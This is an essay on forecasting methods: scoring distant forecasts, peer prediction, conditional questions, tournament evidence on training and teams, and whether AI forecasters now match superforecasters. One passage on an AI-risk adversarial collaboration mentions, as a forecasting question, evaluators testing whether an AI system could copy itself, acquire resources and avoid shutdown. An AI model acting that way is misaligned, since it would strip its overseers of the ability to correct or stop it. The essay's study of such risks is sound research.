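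More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and one of them does separate the groups. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, though only five specialists answered. If he affirms it, the likelihood ratio will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

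## How to score forecasts before the outcome is known

Nick Bostrom's opinion in 2030 will be one early test of the disagreement between people who fear AI and people who don't, but most of what they disagree about lies decades later. Forecasters who get quick results can learn from mistakes, build a reputation and win prizes for accuracy. All of this is harder when the outcome is decades away. A weather forecaster who is too confident finds out within months, while an economist forecasting 2050 can repeat the same mistake for a whole career. Readers can't tell which long-range forecasters are good, so they may follow whoever has the best story. Prizes also motivate less, because $100 payable in 2050 is worth only about $31 in 2026 at 5% interest.

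Disagreements about rare events take even longer to settle. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research on superforecasters used questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%. For rare events, they write, we may have to wait centuries to learn who is well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After a century without one, the likelihood ratio favours the lower estimate by only 2.5 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 254 years without a catastrophe.

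### How accuracy falls with distance

Substitutes for the outcome can help only if someone knows something about the distant future, and there is little evidence on whether anyone does. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, by a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that old forecasts made ten or more years ahead were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities.

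*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for an exception. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate columns show the score someone would have received by knowing in advance how often such changes would happen and assigning that probability to every case.

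| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Nuclear weapons: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, but it didn't vanish. Over 25 years, nuclear experts gave countries that declared themselves nuclear powers an average 72% chance of doing so, compared with 9% for countries that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else.

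The scores look impressive partly because change was rare. A forecaster who answered 0% for every country over 25 years would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the experts' advantage rests on three countries. Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI abilities change much faster than borders, so forecasts about them probably lose accuracy sooner.

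A single nuclear war could also have reversed the ranking. The nuclear experts thought one less likely than the others did, and they scored better because none happened. If one had broken out by 2007, their average score would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else.

Researchers can immediately check whether a long-range forecast is consistent. Someone who sees a steady 10% risk every five years should put the risk over 25 years at 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little for longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct arithmetic and were also the most accurate. But a consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong, so researchers can use this test to identify careless forecasters but not accurate ones.

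### Predicting other forecasters

In **reciprocal scoring**, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve in time, or at all.

Suppose a forecast earns $100 minus 10 cents times the square of its difference, in percentage points, from the other team's median. If that median is 12%, a forecast of 10% earns $99.60 and a forecast of 30% earns $67.60. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might reward accuracy. If each team expects the other to look for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

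Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer other than their most careful estimate. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling, and agreeing on any of these wins the same prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, 500 million is the only answer that can win. The method therefore depends on forecasters trusting one another to be diligent.

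It can also encourage people to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure report that raises her estimate from 10% to 30%, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that the other team has found it too. Under the bonus rule above, her best answer is 25% (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10), with an expected bonus of $92.50. Giving her true estimate of 30% would earn $90 on average. Large teams reduce this problem. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, a team of 12 will miss it 28% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a team of 50.

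To test the method, Karger, Monrad and their co-authors asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win a $100 bonus by being closest to the outcome, one by being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and one by lottery. Median accuracy was nearly the same in the outcome and panel groups (−0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better) and clearly worse in the lottery group (−0.34). On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the panel group was slightly less accurate than the outcome group.

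This is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel's answers can motivate people as well as predicting reality. It is weaker evidence about distant questions, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, which were known within four weeks. A panel answering a question about 2100 would have no such incentive to be accurate.

The second test was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid-19, and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But their pooled forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021 was too low. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and nearly 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

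The policy rankings could still be useful, and parts of them match later research. But the teams judged a three-week stay-at-home order to be the most effective single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though some of the orders studied were less strict. Both teams could draw on the same published models and news stories, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

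### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring is a form of **peer prediction**, a family of methods that score people against one another's answers. The economist Dražen Prelec's 2004 method, the **Bayesian truth serum**, asks people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. Each answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score best. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

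The rule encourages honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. Suppose economists think it equally likely that 20% or 60% of their colleagues privately expect AI to cause mass unemployment. An economist who expects it herself should count her own view as evidence and put a 75% chance on the 60% figure. She will therefore expect her colleagues to underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else answers honestly, she can expect a score of 0.11 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. Karger and his co-authors cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

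Because honest answers can still be wrong, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017 choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. For example, many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and assume that nearly everyone agrees. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common, so they predict that most people will choose Philadelphia. Harrisburg is therefore a more common answer than people predicted.

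This method might have helped with the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Suppose 75% of people in the industry believed the claim and thought 95% of their colleagues did too, while the other 25%, all veteran engineers, rejected it but expected 80% of their colleagues to believe it. On average, people would have predicted that about 9% would reject the claim. Because 25% actually rejected it, the method would have rated the claim false. An anonymous survey might also have reached engineers who kept quiet in public.

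The engineers, however, had data that settled the question. For a question such as how AI will affect employment in 2050, there may be no informed minority, so a surprisingly popular answer may be only a guess.

### Questions that a later panel decides

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used another substitute, a later vote by its own members. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. The vote gives the organisers a way to score the answers, since no official statistic measures "AI progress".

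The Institute first reported the panel's average answers, including the 23% for rapid progress, as the chances of each scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected because the panel had predicted each scenario's share of a vote rather than its chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two experts can give the same answer while holding very different beliefs. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average, but the first thinks it has no chance of winning. In December 2025 the Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario.

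Asking for the chance that "rapid" will get the most votes would fix this error, but the vote would still depend on how panel members interpret events. One of the survey's authors said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, while a critic thought the same scenario came close to describing human-level AI. If people disagree this much about the present, the 2030 vote will partly measure which narratives panel members believe.

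### Early events that would change a late forecast

Conditional questions partly tie a distant forecast to something observable. Forecasters name an event that could happen soon, then estimate the distant outcome twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 15%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate should fall to 2.5%, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. The question of whether the sign will appear is informative because either answer would change her estimate. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a collection of code and data, the risk is 3% whatever the answer to the early question, so that question is useless for learning about the risk.

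*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters to find informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It linked the questions in tree diagrams that show how each early event changes the probability of later ones. By the superforecasters' own estimates, the average question for 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, but nobody yet knows whether those estimates were right. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most useful early events and how each would change the long-term risk.

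Forecasts that are conditional on a policy don't show what the policy would cause. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors note that governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths in a year with a mask rule even if she thinks the rule saves lives. She may also think a catastrophe is more likely if governments pause AI development, because they would probably do so only after something alarming. To judge the effect of the pause itself, she has to imagine governments imposing it immediately, with everything else unchanged.

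In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to study an entrenched disagreement about AI risk. The study, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an **adversarial collaboration**, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included AI specialists who were concerned about the technology, and sceptics who were mostly superforecasters. According to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%.

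The groups had started at 25% and 0.1%, and many participants didn't credit the discussions for their changes. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. The groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might provide some of that evidence, such as whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, even one of the best questions would close the 20-point gap by only about one point.

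The groups disagreed less about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The dispute was therefore largely about speed, but early evidence will probably not settle most of it.

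Scientists who collaborate with their critics also rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of participants reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which can be progress even without agreement.

### Whether a shared story could corrupt these methods

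Karger, Monrad and their co-authors show mathematically why reciprocal scoring should work, but they assume that each forecaster's information is right on average. Individual errors then cancel out, and predicting the other team's forecast is the same as predicting the truth. A shared story stops the errors from cancelling out, as it does with market prices, so the two teams can agree closely on a wrong answer.

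The reward can even push an informed person towards the mistake. In their model, she cares about both the truth and the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say. Suppose she thinks the right answer is 10% but expects a popular story to lead the others to 30%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should answer 20%. If she cares three times as much about the prize, she should answer 25%. A larger prize would normally encourage more careful research, but here it also makes her conform.

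Karger and his co-authors recommend using people with strong records as the benchmark, because skilled forecasters should be less biased. This would not have been enough on the 2022 tournament's question about an Olympiad gold medal, where the typical superforecaster answered 2.3% and the typical specialist 8.6%. Scoring by closeness to the superforecasters' median would have favoured the superforecaster, but the specialist had the better (lower) Brier score once the outcome was known, 0.84 against 0.95.

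A shared story would affect each method differently, as the table shows.

| Method | How a story could distort it | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Both teams believe the story, so they agree | Teams that start from rival narratives |
| Surprisingly popular answers | The story spreads faster than people realise, so its answer is more common than predicted | Informed doubters who know how popular the story is |
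| A later panel's vote | Members interpret events through the story | Measurable criteria alongside the vote |
| Conditional questions | People take their conditional probabilities from the story | Early events that people can check |

Rival teams would make reciprocal scoring harder to fool. Karger and his co-authors describe a proposal by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. A similar exercise on AI could reward people who expect slow change for accurately predicting the forecasts of people who expect rapid change, and vice versa. This would measure how well people understand the opposing case, but not whether their own forecasts are correct.

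Researchers could measure how much a story worsens forecasts by using questions that resolve within weeks. They could give two reciprocal-scoring teams the data and the same vivid but uninformative story, and two other teams only the data. If the teams with the story agreed with each other as closely as the other two did but made worse forecasts, organisers would know that they can't rely on agreement between teams to detect when a story has misled both.

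## Which habits and methods improve judgement

Scoring rules reward people for accurate forecasts but don't teach them how to make them. Researchers have tested several habits that might help, with very uneven results. The table lists these habits from the best supported to the least.

| Practice | Test | Result | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training in probability | Random assignment in a forecasting tournament | Scores 6–12% better in each of four years | About three months on average |
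| Working in teams | Random assignment in the same tournament | Untrained people's errors 17% smaller early in a question, 38% smaller near its end | About three months on average |
| Having to answer for accuracy | Random assignment of over 1,000 forecasters | More accurate than having to answer for method | Up to ten months |
| Extending a measured trend | Contests using past business and economic data | Simple methods about as good as complex ones | Up to six years |
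| Starting from comparable cases | Comparison of methods on finished projects | More accurate forecasts of cost and duration | Often years |
| Arguing the opposite case | Laboratory experiments | Less overconfidence, slightly smaller errors | None |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Random assignment of 50 intelligence analysts | No gain in accuracy | None |

### Training and teams

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012.

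Some forecasters in the Good Judgment Project took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Some worked in teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. In the second year, the project put the 60 best performers from the first year into five teams and called them superforecasters.

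The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. The original scores add up the errors for both possible answers, so they are halved here to match the scale used earlier, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
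| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always answered 50%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the people working alone were in the last, after months of news. Working in elite teams doesn't explain all of this difference, because the project had chosen the teams' members for skill. Their scores didn't drift back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's results had been luck. Superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone.

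On average, teams did not fall for the same story together, though they could have. In the first year, one group worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were spread. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without this information and less accurate than teams, so discussion improved accuracy beyond what seeing the forecasts did.

Forecasters with good habits can still score badly. One forecasting question was whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or officer by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

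Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that their project beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts. Its best formula gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts, then pushed the combined figure towards 0% or 100%. This push can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each reach 70% from independent evidence. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so together it justifies odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%, rather than their average of 70%.

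If both have read the same article, however, their combined estimate should still be 70%. Raising it to 84% would count one piece of evidence twice and enlarge any error the article caused by displacing evidence. A formula that works for a varied crowd could therefore make estimates worse in a debate where everyone has absorbed the same narrative.

### Comparable cases

In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Those who reported using comparable cases were the most accurate, although people who choose that method may be better forecasters anyway.

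Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed starting from similar past cases in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into **reference class forecasting**. A planner gathers similar finished projects, finds how far each one missed its budget, and uses the distribution of those errors to correct the new estimate.

An early use of reference class forecasting was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, which brought it to about £320 million. But half of a set of earlier rail projects had exceeded their estimates by more than 40%, and a fifth had done so by more than 57%. Based on those projects, a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and one of £400 million had an 80% chance. Edinburgh later folded the line into a different scheme, so nobody could compare the forecast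 with the line's actual cost.

In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with standard project-management methods on real projects and found that reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and duration. Researchers have not randomly assigned whole projects to different forecasting methods.

The main difficulty in using base rates for AI is choosing which past cases to compare it with. Someone who compares it with electricity will expect decades of delay before large productivity gains, while someone who compares it with smartphones will expect people to adopt it within a few years. A persuasive story can determine the choice, and the resulting base rate then looks like evidence against competing stories. One way to guard against this is to calculate the base rate for several sets of past cases before deciding which set is best. If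 the results are 10%, 15% and 50%, reporting the range is more honest than reporting any single figure.

### Trends

In 2000 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported on a contest that tested forecasting methods on 3,003 business and economic time series. Simple methods did about as well as complex ones, up to six years ahead for yearly data. Methods that gradually flatten a trend were among the reliable ones, because most growth eventually slows.

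The same habit has hurt forecasts of AI test scores, since forecasters expected the trend to level off too soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the second year of Steinhardt's forecasting contests, machine learning researchers improved their calibration, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. General forecasting skill apparently didn't make up for a poor sense of how fast the field was moving.

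A reasonable rule is to start with the measured trend and depart from it only for a specific reason with a date attached. Someone can check a reason like "Chip supply will run short in 2028", but not one as general as "Exponential trends never last".

### Arguing the opposite case

In an experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), people with strong views on the death penalty read one study that supported their view and one that opposed it. Telling them to be fair didn't help much. When the researchers instead asked them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, their views no longer became more extreme.

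In debates about AI, someone who dismisses the payroll study of young workers because ADP's clients are unrepresentative can ask whether she would have raised that objection if the study had found no decline in employment.

The gains in accuracy are modest. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, assume they were wrong, and estimate again. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by about 4%, compared with almost nothing for people who simply answered twice. Averaging with a stranger's answer reduced it by about 7%.

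Imagining alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome was inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to find. Two or three good counterarguments may be better than a long list. Imagining alternatives can also inflate the probabilities people assign to them, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada, so the estimates still have to add up to 100%.

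### Answering for the method or the result

An organisation can judge forecasters by their results or by how well they reasoned. Early laboratory work favoured judging the reasoning, because people who feared being blamed for a bad outcome became defensive.

In a ten-month study, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand tournament forecasters to be accountable for accuracy, process, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group accountable for neither. Accountability for accuracy worked better than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who had to justify their process wrote explanations that were more useful to other people, and readers of those explanations became more accurate.

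Nobody can check in 2026 whether a forecast about 2050 is accurate, so on the most disputed questions about AI, organisations can only judge a forecaster's process, which is the weaker method. A judge who shares the forecaster's narrative may also be too easily persuaded by her reasoning. Adding some questions that resolve within months would let an organisation judge accuracy as well.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

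The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed the **analysis of competing hypotheses**, a method that intelligence agencies teach and that seems suited to judging rival narratives. Analysts list all the explanations and rate each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. They discard evidence that fits every explanation equally well and choose the explanation with the least evidence against it.

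The last step conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose four observations are each three times as probable if A is true as if B is, and a fifth is nine times as probable if B is true as if A is. If the observations are independent, together they favour A by 9 to 1 (3⁴/9). An analyst might rate the first four as consistent with A and neutral for B, and the fifth as inconsistent with A. If she counted only inconsistent evidence, she would choose B.

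*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British analysts, half of whom first received half a day of training in it. Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and analysts knew how common 12 traits were in each. By Bayes' rule, the man most likely belonged to the third tribe, with a probability of 46%.

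| What analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of how informative each trait was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' sizes (base rates) | 12% | 52% |

The method drew analysts' attention to how informative the evidence was but distracted them from the base rates, which it doesn't include. Analysts also didn't follow it fully, and only 5 of the 25 trained in it relied on inconsistent evidence alone.

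The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% for untrained analysts and 177% for trained ones. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted figures brought the reduction to 61%. Adjusting random numbers reduces their error by about as much, so the 35% reduction reflects arithmetic rather than insight, but the adjustment takes almost no effort.

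The sample was small, and real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, and the method again did no better than using no technique. Its layout may be part of the problem, because *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that listing hypotheses in rows rather than columns may work better.

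*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) argues that defenders are probably wrong to say an imperfect method is better than none. The neglected base rates in the tribe experiment are an example of the harm. Listing rival explanations is still sensible, but the next step should be to estimate how probable the evidence is under each one.

### The claim that AI matches superforecasters

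An AI system could apply the better-supported habits to thousands of questions at little cost. But the debate over whether AI forecasts well enough to be worth using is itself full of stories. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, includes one start-up founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results.

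ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about events that have not yet happened, provides more systematic evidence. Half are "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and the rest are "market" questions from forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

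"Indistinguishable" is a weaker result than "equal", because noisy data can hide a real gap. The Institute acknowledged this and described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Its main points were:

- **An old baseline.** Superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. AI systems have since answered different questions, and a statistical adjustment bridges the gap. The Good Judgment Project's own trials suggest that teams would have done better.
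- **Easy question types.** Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, resemble dataset questions.
- **Copying.** AI systems saw a market price for many questions, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Institute had already published much of this information itself.

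Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined what ForecastBench's market score measures, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Repeating the price shown in the question would score about 71, while the superforecasters scored about 76 and Cassi's system about 77. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, but they had also seen the prices, so their scores show that they added a little to the market's judgement.

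The copying objection is therefore strong against most systems and weaker against the best one. A separate problem is that a system that follows market prices would copy any overreaction to a story. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung towards the view that US interest rates would stop rising, while superforecasters barely moved and were right. This is one example that the company chose, so it can't show how often superforecasters resist such swings.

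Later results address the objection about the old baseline. Metaculus runs a tournament in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots. The professionals can discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see their forecasts. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
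|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gave the summer figure on 1 December. A gap of 0.26 could easily be chance. The top four individuals in the summer season were still human, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

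Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the public leaderboard.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's proof appeared in September. AI systems learn from what people write, so they may absorb people's narratives along with the data. Alexander also reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind policymakers most need.

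### Working one claim through

The claim "AI now forecasts as well as the best humans" is too vague to score. Splitting it up makes most of it checkable:

- On 30 June 2027, will any AI system have a better overall ForecastBench score than the median of a new group of superforecasters? The Institute planned a fresh round for autumn 2026. The question is void if no new results exist by then.
- Will the bot team's average score against Metaculus professionals be above zero across the seasons that end in 2027?
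- Suppose AI systems give ten AI milestones a 20% chance each in January 2027. Will five or more happen by December? If the systems are well calibrated and the milestones are independent, the chance is only about 3%.

A base rate for the ForecastBench question could come from how often AI systems kept earlier leads. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary board in March 2026, and by mid-April only one still did. That is a rate of one in four, but the sample is tiny. A common correction adds one success and one failure, which makes the rate two in six, or 33%.

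The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that AI trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points and had improved by 0.015 in a year. Extrapolating that trend put parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Treating the interval as a bell curve gives about a 90% chance of parity by the end of June 2027, if the new superforecasters are no better than the old ones.

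The ForecastBench trend has a good record. It implied parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and August for market questions, and AI systems reached it in May and at the end of June, respectively. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which were much later. Superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2033.

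The superforecasters' median implies less than a 50% chance by mid-2027, perhaps 35%. Averaging the three estimates (33%, 90% and 35%) gives 53%. The superforecasters answered before the summer's results, and leaving out their estimate raises the average to about 62%. A careful forecaster should therefore give a probability between 50% and 65%, which is far less certain than either side's headlines.

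She should also write down now what would change her mind. Suppose she thinks the bots have a 30% chance of beating the Metaculus professionals by a statistically significant margin next season if AI is going to lead ForecastBench in June, and an 8% chance if it isn't. A significant win would raise her forecast that AI will lead from 53% to 81%, and any other result would lower it to 46%. If she waited until she saw the result, she could treat a narrow win as decisive or a loss as bad luck.

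Several people should do all this separately, then compare answers and take the median. They shouldn't move the median closer to 0% or 100%, because they will all have read about the same leaderboards. If they disagree widely, each can argue the opposite case to find out whether they disagree about the trend or about how much better the new superforecasters will be.

The answer in June, whatever it is, will be little help in judging forecasts for 2040. A group could score those forecasts with a substitute for the distant outcome, such as reciprocal scoring, but the result would depend mostly on the choice of base rate.

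### Beyond a year

The tournament's questions were open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes their time horizon as months to a year. The Metaculus seasons are even shorter.

In the tournament, training reduced errors among people working alone by 9% in a question's first week and by 6–8% in its last, in both years, so its benefit depended little on how close the answer was. The benefit of teams grew as the answer approached, rising among untrained people from 5% to 29% in the first year and from 17% to 38% in the second. Sharing news probably explains much of this growth, and news helps less with a question about 2040. Training in base rates and probability may therefore carry over to distant questions better than teamwork does, though even first-week forecasts were usually made only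 months before the answer was known.

No randomised trial has tested any of these practices on questions that take a decade to resolve. ForecastBench includes some questions that look up to ten years ahead, but the ten-year questions from its first round, in July 2024, won't resolve until 2034.
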